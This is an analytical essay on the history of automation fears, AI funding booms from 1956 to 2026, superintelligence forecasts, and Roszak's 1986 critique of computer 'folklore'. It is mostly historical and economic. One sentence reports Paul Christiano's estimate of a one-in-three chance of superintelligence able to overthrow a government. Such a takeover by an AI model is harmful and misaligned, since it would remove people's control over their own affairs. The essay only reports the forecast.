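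The 1930s fear of automation began in prosperous years, and the Depression then spread it. By 1933 Davis's question seemed to have been answered, and even Albert Einstein was blaming the Depression largely on labor-saving technology. But output had collapsed along with employment. If machines had been doing the work of the unemployed, factories would have kept producing about as much as before with fewer people. Davis's concern was reasonable, and mass unemployment did follow, but mostly for reasons he had not mentioned.

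### Jobs in 2026

Fear of AI is widespread in 2026 even though unemployment is low, making this the clearest exception since 1927 to the proposition that fear of automation rises with unemployment. Fox Business' *Nobel economist warns AI doomsday job fears could become self-fulfilling prophecy* cites a March Quinnipiac poll in which 70 percent of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. The unemployment rate fell to 4 percent in November, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026).

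The unemployment rate may make the job market look better than it is. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, and unemployment fell only because the labor force shrank by 178,000. People who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reported that the labor force had shrunk by a million over the year. If all of them had stayed and failed to find work, the rate would be about 4.6 percent, given a labor force of roughly 170 million. That is an upper limit, since many will have retired or left the country. Economists disagreed about the November figures. One called them "awesomely strong" because nearly everyone who wanted a job had one, while another pointed out that with almost no net immigration, the country needs few new jobs to keep the rate steady.

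The national unemployment rate can also obscure weak employment in one group. Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement. If these young workers would normally hold 2 percent of all jobs, and all the missing workers were unemployed, the national rate would rise by only about 0.4 percentage points, which an ordinary change in the economy could easily offset.

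In November the Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group, and the organization RAISE US estimated that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend implied. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. Unlike the 700,000 decline, which is a count, the 1.5 million estimate assumes that the earlier trend would have continued. The gap came from jobs that employers never filled, so it would not show up in layoff data. The two organizations named AI as a possible cause. Heavy hiring just after the pandemic and a sharp rise in interest rates in the year before the decline began may also have contributed.

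Evidence from other countries is mixed. Statistics Canada found no broad sign that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and noted that young people's hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a general slowdown in Canada. The Banque de France's findings on hiring were closer to Stanford's. It found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, which is consistent with an effect of AI, but it could not detect a fall in the total number of people employed in those occupations.

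Some of the disagreement is about what "technological unemployment" means. Küsters and Schneider (2025), in *What is Technological Unemployment*, examined 153 articles in leading economics journals and found that most definitions were brief and imprecise. Some economists apply the term to any group of workers who lose their jobs to a machine, and others only to a rise in the overall unemployment rate. They also disagree about whether the unemployment has to last. If AI caused the Stanford result, it could be technological unemployment under the first definition, but a national rate of 4 percent seems to show that there is none under the second.

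### Why timing cannot settle it

Even if fear of automation rose and fell exactly with unemployment, that would not show the fear was baseless. In the example where sales grow by 2 percent, weak demand and machines are both part of the reason fewer people have work. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that routine jobs in the United States have disappeared mostly during recessions and have not come back afterwards. If employers tend to replace people with machines in bad years, workers who start to worry about machines in a slump may be noticing that this is happening.

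Fear of automation could also cause unemployment rather than result from it, and the two would still rise together. Shiller argued that people who expected machines to take their jobs in the 1930s spent less, which put others out of work. He gave the same warning about AI in June 2026. But the alarms of the mid-1990s and late 2010s did not set off a recession, so such fear is unlikely to cause one by itself.

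A prediction of job losses can be correct for particular workers even if it is wrong about total employment. Mokyr and his co-authors judged predictions of widespread technological unemployment largely wrong, but factories destroyed the trade of Britain's handloom weavers within about a generation after 1815. By many estimates, wages took longer than an average working life to catch up with productivity.

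The commission of 1966 worried that progress might leave people with little education stranded. Akst cites a later study that found the median earnings of American men aged 25 to 64 fell by 28 percent between 1969 and 2009 after inflation, and by 66 percent for those who had not finished high school. Technology was only one of the causes, along with trade and other changes in who was working. Some people had stopped worrying in 1966 because unemployment was 3.8 percent, but the unemployment rate could not have predicted this fall in earnings.

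### Fear of job loss and belief in a singularity

People can predict that machines will take jobs without predicting a singularity, and they can predict a singularity without predicting job losses. Simon expected machines to be capable of any human work by 1980, but thought that comparative advantage would keep people employed. In 1966 he called automation a "bogeyman" and said people should save their worry for problems such as poverty and nuclear weapons. Heilbroner feared mass unemployment from machines that could sort, file and calculate, tasks that don't require intelligence.

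Singularity forecasts do not seem to follow the unemployment rate. I. J. Good published his argument about ultraintelligent machines in 1965, when unemployment averaged 4.5 percent. It averaged 4.2 percent in 1999, 5.1 percent in 2005 and 4.0 percent in 2024, the years of Ray Kurzweil's books, and was again around 4 percent when Sam Altman and Jack Clark announced in 2026 that the singularity had begun. The exceptions are Vernor Vinge's statements of 1983 and 1993, when unemployment was 9.6 and 6.9 percent. The postwar average is a little under 6 percent, so most of these statements came in fairly good years for workers. So few dates can't establish a pattern, but they don't support the idea that singularity forecasts come from a shortage of jobs. If the forecasts follow the economy at all, they are more likely to follow share prices and research budgets.

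## Investment booms, research funding and promises of thinking machines

If promises of thinking machines depend on money, they should be common when money is plentiful and rare when it is scarce. But "money" could mean the state of the whole economy, share prices or AI research budgets, which have often moved in different directions.

### Military money, 1956 to 1973

The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that gave AI its name. After that, most of the field's money came from the military. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh writes that the military accounted for about 80 percent of federal research spending in the 1950s.

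In November 1957, about six weeks after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years. The Pentagon founded its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) early the next year. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) argues that predictions by Simon and Allen Newell persuaded ARPA to fund AI on a new scale. The mathematician Richard Bellman had objected that the predictions were "magnificent" but "not scientific writing". Simon and Newell replied that they wanted intellectual leaders to start paying attention.

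The order of events fits Garvey's argument, but ARPA's money went mostly to MIT and Stanford at first, and Simon's institution, Carnegie, became a large recipient only later. Researchers also had little need to make bold promises to get money from the agency's computing office. Its first director, J. C. R. Licklider, was a cautious forecaster, and his office gave grants without formal competition or demands for specific results. According to Techopedia, one of these grants gave MIT $2.2 million in 1963.

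Machine translation lost its funding first. The US government had spent about $20 million on it when the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) issued its discouraging report in 1966. Hutchins (1996) wrote that the report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years and made interest in the subject "almost shameful". Nelson (1967) found only a few American projects left and thought the report might give the field "the wilted elegance of a pressed flower".

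The rest of the field was no more careful after the report. In 1967, a year later, Marvin Minsky promised a solution to artificial intelligence "within a generation". His laboratory had a different funder, ARPA, which was still supporting it.

The early 1970s brought cuts to AI research funding. In Britain, the applied mathematician James Lighthill wrote a report in 1973 that attacked the idea of a general science of machine intelligence. According to Haigh, the research council had commissioned it to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh. Michie had surveyed computer scientists about human-level AI in 1972. British support soon shrank to a couple of universities. In the United States, Congress barred ARPA in 1973 from funding work without a direct military use.

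The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Garvey quotes, recalled that researchers had promised ARPA far too much. They felt they could not promise less in the next proposal, "so they promised more". Some contracts worth two million dollars a year then fell to almost nothing. Patrick Winston, the head of MIT's AI laboratory, recalled that the exaggeration came from the days when funding was hard to get. If he was right, promises can grow because money is short, which is the reverse of the proposition.

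It is not clear that the 1970s were an AI winter, although a 2014 copy of Wikipedia's *AI winter* dates the first major one to 1974–80. Haigh found that membership of the main American society for AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, or about 23 percent a year. The elite laboratories suffered while the field as a whole grew quickly. Yet according to Muehlhauser, a search for dated forecasts of human-level AI found only three published between 1971 and 1992. Researchers had seen Simon's 1967 deadline for a computer chess champion pass unmet, and that probably restrained them more than tight budgets did.

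### Expert systems and the threat from Japan

The second boom came from expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who had studied under Simon, thought a program with a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional's judgement. The showpiece was a program at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation that worked out which parts each customer's order needed. Digital said this program and a related system saved more than $40 million a year.

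In 1981 the Japanese government announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan for computers that could reason and understand language. Feigenbaum praised it in a speech in Tokyo, then went home and toured American computer science departments to warn about it. Garvey's interpretation is that AI researchers had lost the credibility to make promises, so Feigenbaum used a threat instead. It worked very well, judging by the budgets Garvey gives:

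| Programme | Sponsor | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | Japan | $500 million over ten years |
| Strategic Computing | United States | $1 billion over ten years |
| Alvey | United Kingdom | $500 million |
| ESPRIT | European Community | $1.5 billion over five years |

The Western programmes together cost six times as much as the Japanese one that had prompted them, though much of that money went to chips and other computing research. Companies also invested, and the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

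There was no matching boom in forecasts of human-level AI, although the simple version of the proposition implies there should have been. Muehlhauser concluded that the excitement was mainly about useful, narrow products. The three dated forecasts he mentions, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, had little to do with expert systems. They were based on extending trends in computing power to the point where it would match the brain's.

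Experienced researchers became more cautious as the money came in. At the field's annual meeting in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale described a "deep unease" among colleagues who remembered the last round of promises. He sketched a worst case in which the self-driving vehicles and the start-ups failed and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. Some people were already calling this the "AI winter", so the term dates from the boom, when they had the most to lose by using it openly.

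The decade still fits the proposition in one respect. With the writer Pamela McCorduck, Feigenbaum argued in 1983 that knowledge was replacing raw materials as the source of national wealth. Without a programme of its own, they warned, America would become "the first great postindustrial agrarian society". That is a forecast of a break in human affairs, and it doesn't require a machine that thinks like a person. Anyone testing the proposition has to decide whether it counts. (Joseph Weizenbaum, an AI researcher turned critic, thought the new claims were much the same as Simon's old ones.)

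McDermott's worst case largely came true. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, also by Haigh and published in Communications of the ACM, recounts that the Pentagon gave up its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987. Companies that had bought software to replace experts found they had to hire new experts to maintain it. By 1989, Digital had 59 technical staff doing this. Even at $100,000 each, they would have cost about $6 million a year, so Digital still came out well ahead, but few other companies had $40 million to save.

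These swings in AI funding do not match the business cycle. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, called roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". Those years include the recessions of 1980 and 1981–82, and the second took American unemployment to its highest level since the Second World War. Hard times may have helped Feigenbaum by making his warning about Japan more persuasive while American factories were closing. The collapse in AI funding began during an economic expansion that lasted until 1990.

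Singularity forecasts didn't follow the rise and fall of funding either. Moravec published *Mind Children* in 1988, as the boom was ending, and predicted that affordable computers would match the human brain by about 2030. Vernor Vinge presented his essay on the coming singularity in 1993, when AI was close to its low point. Both relied on the falling price of hardware, which continued to drop through the AI winter, so their arguments didn't depend on a thriving AI industry.

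### The dot-com boom

Investors in the late 1990s had plenty of money but little interest in AI. American venture capitalists invested about $8 billion in 1995 and about $100 billion in 2000, mostly in internet, software and telecommunications companies. Many researchers working on what would now count as AI preferred to call it machine learning or pattern recognition.

Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, with its law of accelerating returns, came out in 1999. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index peaked on 10 March 2000. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*.

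Joy had met Kurzweil at a technology conference in 1998 and read part of his book before publication. Until then Joy had expected Moore's law to run out around 2010. Progress in molecular electronics convinced him that it could continue to 2030, which would make computers about a million times as powerful (twenty doublings, one every eighteen months). He feared that robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines would be able to copy themselves, so that a single accident or malicious person could do unlimited harm. He proposed that people give up the most dangerous lines of research.

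Joy is a poor example of someone selling a promise, although the dates fit the proposition perfectly. His company made a great deal of money from the boom, but he was asking his own industry to stop. He also rejected the autonomy thesis, since giving up a technology makes sense only if people can choose to. In the essay he describes the boom as a danger, because he thought commercial rewards and competition were driving the research.

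The dot-com boom probably did more to find Kurzweil readers than to shape his forecasts, since he kept the same dates after it ended. The Nasdaq had lost 78 percent of its value by October 2002. That year Kurzweil made a public bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass for human in conversation by 2029. *The Singularity Is Near*, which he published in 2005, gave the same date for human-level machines, though the index was still below half its peak.

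### How promises raise money

Two groups of scholars have tried to explain the link between promises and funding. One group, sociologists of expectations such as Harro van Lente and Mads Borup, studies how promises affect research before anyone knows whether they will come true. In van Lente's account, a promise that funders accept turns into a requirement. For example, if a researcher says that machines could translate Russian and an agency sets up a programme to do it, the researcher must then deliver by a deadline. Rivals must match the promise to compete for the same grants. Researchers then cannot back down without admitting failure, which is the problem Moravec described.

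Competition for funding can produce over-optimistic dates even when every estimate is honest. Suppose a problem will take 20 years and ten teams make honest estimates, spread evenly at random between 10 and 30 years. Their average will be about right. But if the agency funds the team with the shortest estimate, that estimate will on average be just under 12 years, about eight years too short.

This literature also helps explain the puzzle of 1984. Donald MacKenzie, who had studied nuclear missile makers, noticed that confidence in a technology is often highest among people who depend on it but do not build it. He called this the certainty trough, because uncertainty dips for that group. Builders are less certain because they know what goes wrong, and opponents because they distrust the technology. In the expert-systems boom, corporate managers and officials were confident, while McDermott's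 colleagues worried.

In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), the economist Carlota Perez described five great surges since 1771, built in turn on mechanised cotton mills, railways, steel and electricity, the car and mass production, and the microprocessor, which she dated to 1971. Each lasts roughly half a century or more. In her account, profits in the old industries are falling at first, so investors move their money into the new technology. Share prices rise, and investors then buy because prices are rising, until prices no longer reflect what the companies earn. After the crash, the railways or cables remain, and cheap access to them lets ordinary businesses use the technology, often for decades.

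Perez's theory fits the dot-com episode well, since investors lost fortunes on fibre-optic cable that later carried cheap internet traffic. It fits the AI booms less well. Governments funded much of the first two to gain military strength and protection against Japan, not to profit from rising share prices. The timing of the present boom is also a problem. Perez has argued that AI belongs to the information revolution that began in 1971, and in her scheme the speculative frenzy of that revolution should have ended long ago. Classing AI as a sixth revolution would preserve the pattern, but a theory that allows either classification is little help in predicting when the next crash will come.

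The two accounts predict different sequences. If promises raise money, they should come before the funding and be boldest where researchers have to compete for it. If bubbles produce promises, the promises should become more common after prices start to rise and less common when prices fall.

### Late 2026 as a test

The boom that followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is much larger than the earlier ones. Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said in August 2026 that AI infrastructure had accounted for most of America's economic growth in late 2025. He expected more than $10 trillion of capital spending on AI by the end of the decade.

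Investors then got nervous, and by 5 November the Nasdaq had fallen more than 10 percent below its record of 6 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, reported a 4.4 percent drop in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) lists worries including higher interest rates, the returns on AI spending and the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections, which might slow the building of data centres. UBS bank analysts thought construction pauses could put at risk about 30 percent of the American data-centre capacity planned for 2028. Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, also linked the fall to the vote, in which people had overwhelmingly rejected data centres.

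Shares fell again on 4 December. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) cited as one reason that OpenAI's sales had been flat for two months at an annual rate of about $50 billion, nearly 20 percent below the company's target.

Meanwhile, some prominent forecasters shortened their timelines. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

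His reasons were technical. AI had gone from struggling with high-school competition problems in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. He thought AI research would be even easier for AI. Mathematicians want proofs but also new concepts and theories, and the philosopher Toby Ord had argued that AI still offered few of those. AI companies, by contrast, mostly want to know which of many recipes trains a better model, and a machine can test recipes without stopping. He also cited METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed.

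Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quoted a summary of the view of Christiano, an AI safety researcher. According to the summary, Christiano saw a one in three chance, on the current path, of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion published on 27 November, he gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. His opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind the *AI 2027* scenario, put the chance above 50 percent. Erdil doubts that better software can keep speeding up research for long on a fixed supply of chips and data.

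But even Erdil seems to have moved his forecast earlier. In 2025 he and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu appeared on a podcast episode called *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. The title implies a date in the mid-2050s, though it is only a rough guide to either man's view.

Dwarkesh Patel published his change of mind during a slump in share prices, which is evidence against the idea that forecasts simply follow those prices. The evidence is weaker than the dates suggest, because he wrote that his views had shifted over the previous three months. That period began in mid-August, when prices were still rising towards their record, so he did much of his rethinking during the boom.

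The slump was also mostly about who would profit from AI and how fast companies could build. An investor can believe superintelligence is near and still sell shares in a data-centre company with too much debt. *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售* (2026), in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, reports that Anthropic's shares rose more than 4 percent to a record on 4 December, when the main index of chip companies fell 6.4 percent. Investors were withdrawing money from parts of the industry, but AI researchers had largely kept their budgets.

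Patel's technical reasons also depend partly on money. One of his indicators is the daily spending on AI agents by the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers, which rose from about $1,000 to over $7,000 in one summer. The mathematical results came from models that were expensive to train, and he remarked that companies were publishing such results to promote their next releases. Plentiful money can therefore shorten forecasts by paying for better machines, even if it doesn't increase enthusiasm.

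A loss of funding would probably affect the two forecasts differently. Erdil thinks progress needs more chips, so a long halt in construction would give him reason to forecast a later date. Patel's argument depends more on what AI can discover with the chips companies already have.

### Whether forecasts lead or follow

The four booms so far are too few for a firm conclusion. Promises of human-level AI or something beyond it were prominent in three of them, but not in the 1980s boom. If promises were unrelated to funding and each boom had an even chance of coinciding with a wave of them, at least three of the four would do so 31 percent of the time, and all four would do so one time in sixteen. Historians also chose where each boom starts and ends after seeing what happened.

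In the earlier booms, the claims came before the funding. Simon spoke before ARPA existed, and Feigenbaum raised his alarm before Congress and European governments paid for their programmes. The present boom also has roots in such claims. In 2010, twelve years before ChatGPT, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two founders of the leading AI laboratory DeepMind, went to the Singularity Summit to find the investor Peter Thiel, who had helped to fund the event. He became one of their first backers.

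Bold forecasts have tended to come before the money. Funding then attracts more people with something to sell, many of whom promise profits within a few years rather than a new era. That would explain why the expert-systems boom produced so many products and so few dates for human-level AI. This pattern doesn't mean that forecasts cause booms by themselves. Vinge's 1993 essay was as bold as anything Simon said, but AI funding stayed low for years afterwards. Sputnik, fear of Japan and ChatGPT each gave funders a new reason to believe forecasts they could have read earlier.

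In every earlier bust, money for AI fell after the technology had disappointed, so nobody could tell whether the funding cuts or the poor results made researchers more cautious. In late 2026, share prices fell while the technology was improving quickly. If research budgets also fell and the models still got better, observers could see whether forecasts follow funding or technical progress.

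## Theodore Roszak's critique in The Cult of Information

The historian Theodore Roszak published *The Cult of Information* in the spring of 1986, while the expert-systems boom was still under way. He thought much of what the public believed about computers came from people who made money from them. He also argued that their sales talk had changed what people took thinking to be, and that this was the main reason forecasts of intelligent machines sounded plausible.

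### From the counterculture to the home computer

Roszak taught at California State University, Hayward. According to Richardson and Kramer's *The Social Critic Who Predicted Big Tech’s Dark Turn* (2025), he coined the word "counterculture" in a series of magazine articles, and critics hailed *The Making of a Counter Culture* (1969) as a guide to the rebellion of the young. He called the rebels' opponent the "technocracy", a regime of large organisations and experts devoted to efficiency and control. He did not think capitalism alone had produced it: "The profiteering could be eliminated; the technocracy would remain in force." In 1969 he was fairly close to the autonomy thesis, since he expected mature industrial societies to end up with a technocracy whoever owned the factories. By 1986 he put much more of the blame on the owners.

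In between, some members of the counterculture had taken up computers. Roszak (2000), in *From Satori to Silicon Valley*, a 1985 lecture with later additions, described their hope that high technology would bring back a simpler and more democratic life. He called the hope attractive but predicted that corporations and security agencies would use computers for surveillance and control long before personal computers could restore democracy. Richardson and Kramer quote his summary of the enthusiasts' assumption that industry, "pushed to its limit, generates its own best medicine".

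Manufacturers were also selling home computers to families who had little use for them. In the German review *Sammelrezension*, Steinberg (1987) repeated Roszak's observation that most of these machines sat unused in middle-class homes. American universities spent $1.3 billion in 1984 to make students "computer literate", according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Current Books* (1986). Roszak expected computer literacy to go out of date quickly, because each generation of machines was easier to use than the last.

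Roszak did not object to computers themselves. He wrote *The Cult of Information* on a word processor, as Kirkus Reviews pointed out, and in its preface he professed a "healthy respect" for the machines and denied any "doctrinaire technophobia". He made that denial harder to believe in 1994, when he subtitled the second edition "A Neo-Luddite Treatise", after the English workers who had smashed textile machines.

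### How "information" came to mean thought

In *The Computer Trap*, an interview for the magazine *Aurora* from about 1988, Drake asked Roszak what he meant by the "folklore of computers". Roszak answered that every major technology since the steam engine had come with a popular image of what it could do. For computers, the image consisted of promises, predictions and speculation, some from computer scientists and some from science fiction. People had come to believe, he said, that the computer was an evolving organism, that it might be smarter than they were, and that it could duplicate the human mind.

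Roszak traced much of this to a change in the meaning of the word "information". When he was young, it meant facts and figures that came in separate pieces and answered particular questions, and nobody thought it glamorous. In 1948 Claude Shannon, at Bell Laboratories, gave the word a technical meaning so that he could measure how much a channel such as a telephone line could carry. In his theory, a message chosen from *N* equally likely messages carries log₂*N* bits, so one of eight carries three bits, whether the eight are lottery numbers or orders to an army. In Roszak's account, as quoted in The Wilson Quarterly, information could now be "whatever can be coded for transmission through a channel", regardless of what it meant.

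Engineers needed exactly this definition, since a cable has to carry gossip and declarations of war equally well. In Roszak's view, the trouble started when other people took the technical word back into ordinary talk. Any thought that someone can write down can also travel through a cable. All thought therefore began to look like information, and a machine that processes information began to look like a machine that thinks. That inference is a mistake. A postal scale can weigh any book, but nobody concludes that literature consists of weight. (The fact that Shannon left out meaning doesn't show that machines can't handle it, either. His theory simply has no bearing on the question.)

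Roszak ranked knowledge above information. He told Drake that scattered experimental results are information, and the theory that organises them is knowledge. But he cared most about the distinction between information and ideas. He makes his main claim in the book's fifth chapter, *Of Ideas and Data*: "Ideas come first because ideas define, contain, and eventually produce information." For example, census-takers can't count households until somebody has decided what a household is.

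Roszak's favourite example of what he called a "master idea" was "all men are created equal". He said it had nothing to do with information and did not come from research. Somebody could know every recorded fact about the eighteenth century without arriving at it. He wanted schools to teach children to compare and question master ideas through reading, writing and speaking, and to leave computers until high school or college. He was still debating the subject in *Class Wars* (Papert and Roszak, 1997) with Seymour Papert, the MIT mathematician who helped create the Logo programming language for children.

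A reviewer for Kirkus Reviews doubted that important ideas are ever free of information. Another of Roszak's master ideas was that man is a rational animal, and the reviewer replied that an ancient philosopher had drawn this conclusion from observation. The reply weakens Roszak's more sweeping statements. It is less effective against his example of equality, which is largely a claim about how people ought to treat one another. Facts matter even there, since defenders of slavery relied on false claims about the abilities of Africans, and evidence helped to refute them.

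Roszak needed only the weaker claim that facts, however many, do not produce an idea by themselves. This was a reasonable criticism of how many companies practised AI in 1986, when programmers collected facts and rules from specialists and hoped to produce something like judgement.

### Who gains from the folklore

Roszak told Drake, "We are not talking about pure technology, we are talking about merchandise." Manufacturers wanted people to think they needed a computer to store recipes and plan the family budget. He called the warning that children without early computer training would be unemployable "propaganda of the computer industry". Companies also gave universities free equipment and signed academics up for joint development contracts, which Roszak thought was a way of buying off the industry's likeliest critics.

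Roszak was angriest about the military. President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative was a plan to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles, and Roszak put its eventual cost at one or two trillion dollars. It needed software that could make instant decisions about war, and AI researchers had told the government that they could supply it. Roszak called it "almost a criminal act" to promise this after so little success.

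According to Steinberg, Roszak also listed pollsters and governments among those who benefited. Richard Wirthlin had used computerised polling to help elect Reagan. Governments had always lied to the public, and now they could also mislead people by giving them too much information to digest.

Publishers Weekly's review of *The Cult of Information* (1986) named the futurists Alvin Toffler and John Naisbitt among Roszak's targets. Toffler's *The Third Wave* (1980), the successor to *Future Shock*, divided history into waves of agriculture and industry and a third wave that had begun in the 1950s with computers and electronics. He expected millions of people to work from home in what he called the electronic cottage. Naisbitt's *Megatrends* (1982) presented ten trends, the first a shift from an industrial to an information society. He had identified them largely by measuring how much space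 local newspapers gave to each subject.

In *Megatrends*, Naisbitt used "information" and "knowledge" as if they meant the same thing, which annoyed Roszak. In a passage that The Matheson Trust reproduces, Naisbitt wrote that Americans now mass-produced information as they had once mass-produced cars, then almost immediately added that "we now mass-produce knowledge".

Arjay Books' *Forecasting the Future* quotes Roszak's joke that readers of such books might expect to be "living on a diet of floppy disks". He objected that people who sell information still need food, steel and houses. He thought faith in a high-tech service economy made comfortable suburban Americans indifferent to what happened to farms and older industries. Toffler's image of a wave also suggests the autonomy thesis, because people can prepare for a wave but can't decide whether it comes.

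### Joseph Weizenbaum and Langdon Winner

In the 1960s, the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. He was dismayed when users confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people should not give computers certain tasks, such as those that require compassion, even if computers could perform them.

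In 1983 Weizenbaum reviewed a book on Japan's Fifth Generation project for The New York Review of Books and called the computer "a solution looking for problems". As an example, he said American schools were producing poor readers and responded by putting pupils in front of screens without first asking why they read badly. He also told students at the big AI laboratories to find out what their work was for, because he thought it overwhelmingly likely that it was for weapons.

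The political theorist Langdon Winner made a similar argument about democracy in *The Whale and the Reactor*, published the same year as Roszak's book. He used the word "mythinformation" for the belief that computers and easy access to information will automatically produce a better world. Winner expected the organisations that already had power to benefit most from computers. Iliadis (2014), in *The Informational Sublime*, presented Roszak as an early critic of the idea that information itself shapes society, which brings him close to Winner.

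Weizenbaum's argument has held up best because better machines do not weaken a claim about what people ought to do, though he also dismissed as absurd the ambition to match the whole range of human thought. Roszak relied much more on claims about what machines could never do, so his case was more vulnerable to progress in AI.

### Cutting tasks down to fit the machine

Drake asked Roszak how computers could be a threat if they were so limited. Roszak replied that the danger was that people might redesign the mind's tasks so that machines could do them, not that machines would rise to the level of the mind.

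Roszak said that in finance, companies had entrusted important decisions to rigid programs that acted on facts and figures without any mature judgement about the economy. He thought this was one reason the stock market was "going absolutely crazy". In medicine, some people proposed letting an expert system, a clever compilation of many doctors' experience, diagnose patients and prescribe for them. Roszak expected the results to be disastrous. According to Steinberg, the book also describes how analysts in the Vietnam War used stored data to classify villages as hostile, and the computer marked those villages for destruction.

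In each case, people redefine a job as the part a machine can do, give that part to the machine, and tell the public the result is adequate. Roszak described this as taking past experience and "scaling it down to what the computer can do". The loss can be hard to notice later, because the machine does the job well when judged by the new definition.

This warning applies even if Roszak was wrong that AI was impossible. If anything, it applies most strongly to machines that are useful but can't do the whole job.

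### How the critique reaches the singularity

Roszak did not mention a singularity when he discussed the book with Drake, and neither did any of the reviewers quoted here. The idea was still obscure in 1986, seven years before Vernor Vinge's best-known essay on it. Roszak was attacking a more limited forecast, that people would soon build machines smarter than themselves, which is the first step in most singularity forecasts.

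Forecasters often extended a curve of computer power to predict machine intelligence. Time's *Toward an Intelligence Beyond Man's*, for example, reported that computer power had grown tenfold every eight years since 1946, or doubled about every 2.4 years, while raw human intelligence was hardly changing. Those figures seem to imply that machines will eventually overtake people. Roszak would reply that the curve measures calculation, which is different from thinking, so no point on it corresponds to a mind. A forecaster could not then use the doubling time to estimate a date, because no number of doublings would produce a mind. I. J. Good's argument about an intelligence explosion would remain valid, but nobody could ever build the first machine it requires.

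By 2000 Roszak was discussing Vinge directly. In an afterword to his lecture, he quoted Vinge's prediction that once people made machines as smart as humans, they would soon have even smarter ones: "That's the end of the human race within the animal kingdom". He compared this with the NASA scientist Robert Jastrow's forecast that a bold scientist would one day move his mind into a computer and live forever. Roszak saw an ancient wish to escape the body in both forecasts, and traced it back through Descartes to Plato and Pythagoras. He thought this wish might be the emotional reason for the boldest claims about AI.

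Roszak's reading fits Jastrow much better than Vinge, who described how people might lose their place in the world, a prospect that offers little consolation. It also fits badly with Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's finding that forecasters' dates do not follow their own life expectancies. Even if a forecast expresses a hope, it may still turn out to be true.

Some of Jastrow's readers separated the forecast from its supposed inevitability. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought mind and machine could conceivably merge, but noted that most of Jastrow's book portrayed the merger as the almost inevitable outcome of slow evolution. Roszak also rejected the inevitability. He ended another afterword with a passage from Lewis Mumford, the historian who had taught him most about technology, in which the gates of the "technocratic prison" open as soon as people choose to walk out.

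Roszak's warning about handing tasks to machines also suggests that human affairs could change drastically without runaway growth in machine intelligence. People could lose control of their affairs even to unintelligent machines if they hand over enough decisions that the machines don't understand.

### McCarthy's draft and other objections

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", started writing a review of the book in May 1986. The surviving draft is unfinished and includes notes to himself such as "NEED TO REREAD". He described himself as a "rabid" enthusiast for technological progress, capitalism and AI, but agreed with Roszak that people were exaggerating the value of personal computers, computer literacy and the information society. He found Roszak's doubts about access to information "especially warranted", because people did not even make full use of libraries,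 and the new services did not offer to bring the world's literature into the home.

McCarthy denied, however, that this amounted to a cult. A cult has an organisation and a leader, and he saw only "a bunch of fads" and the usual advertising, helped by enthusiasts. In his notes he asked whether Roszak was describing a "deep plot or natural overenthusiasm", and wrote that Roszak did not realise "the hucksters are also running around in circles".

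That remark may be the most useful criticism anyone made of the book. Roszak's account of who profits suggests that the sellers know better than their customers. If McCarthy was right, many of the sellers believed what they were saying. Honest enthusiasts can mislead customers just as badly, and may be more persuasive, but critics can't discredit them by exposing a lie. Roszak's own word "folklore" fits McCarthy's description better than "cult" does, since folklore spreads without anyone in charge.

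A reviewer in Chronicles, a conservative magazine, made a similar objection less politely. He agreed that the industry had oversold computers in schools and that machines could never replace some forms of human intelligence. But he thought many ordinary people, including daily computer users, already knew this. In his view, anyone who saw more than normal hucksterism had to believe in a conspiracy and an enormously gullible public. He also pointed out that speech and writing record nonsense as readily as sense, so people have always had to tell the difference for themselves.

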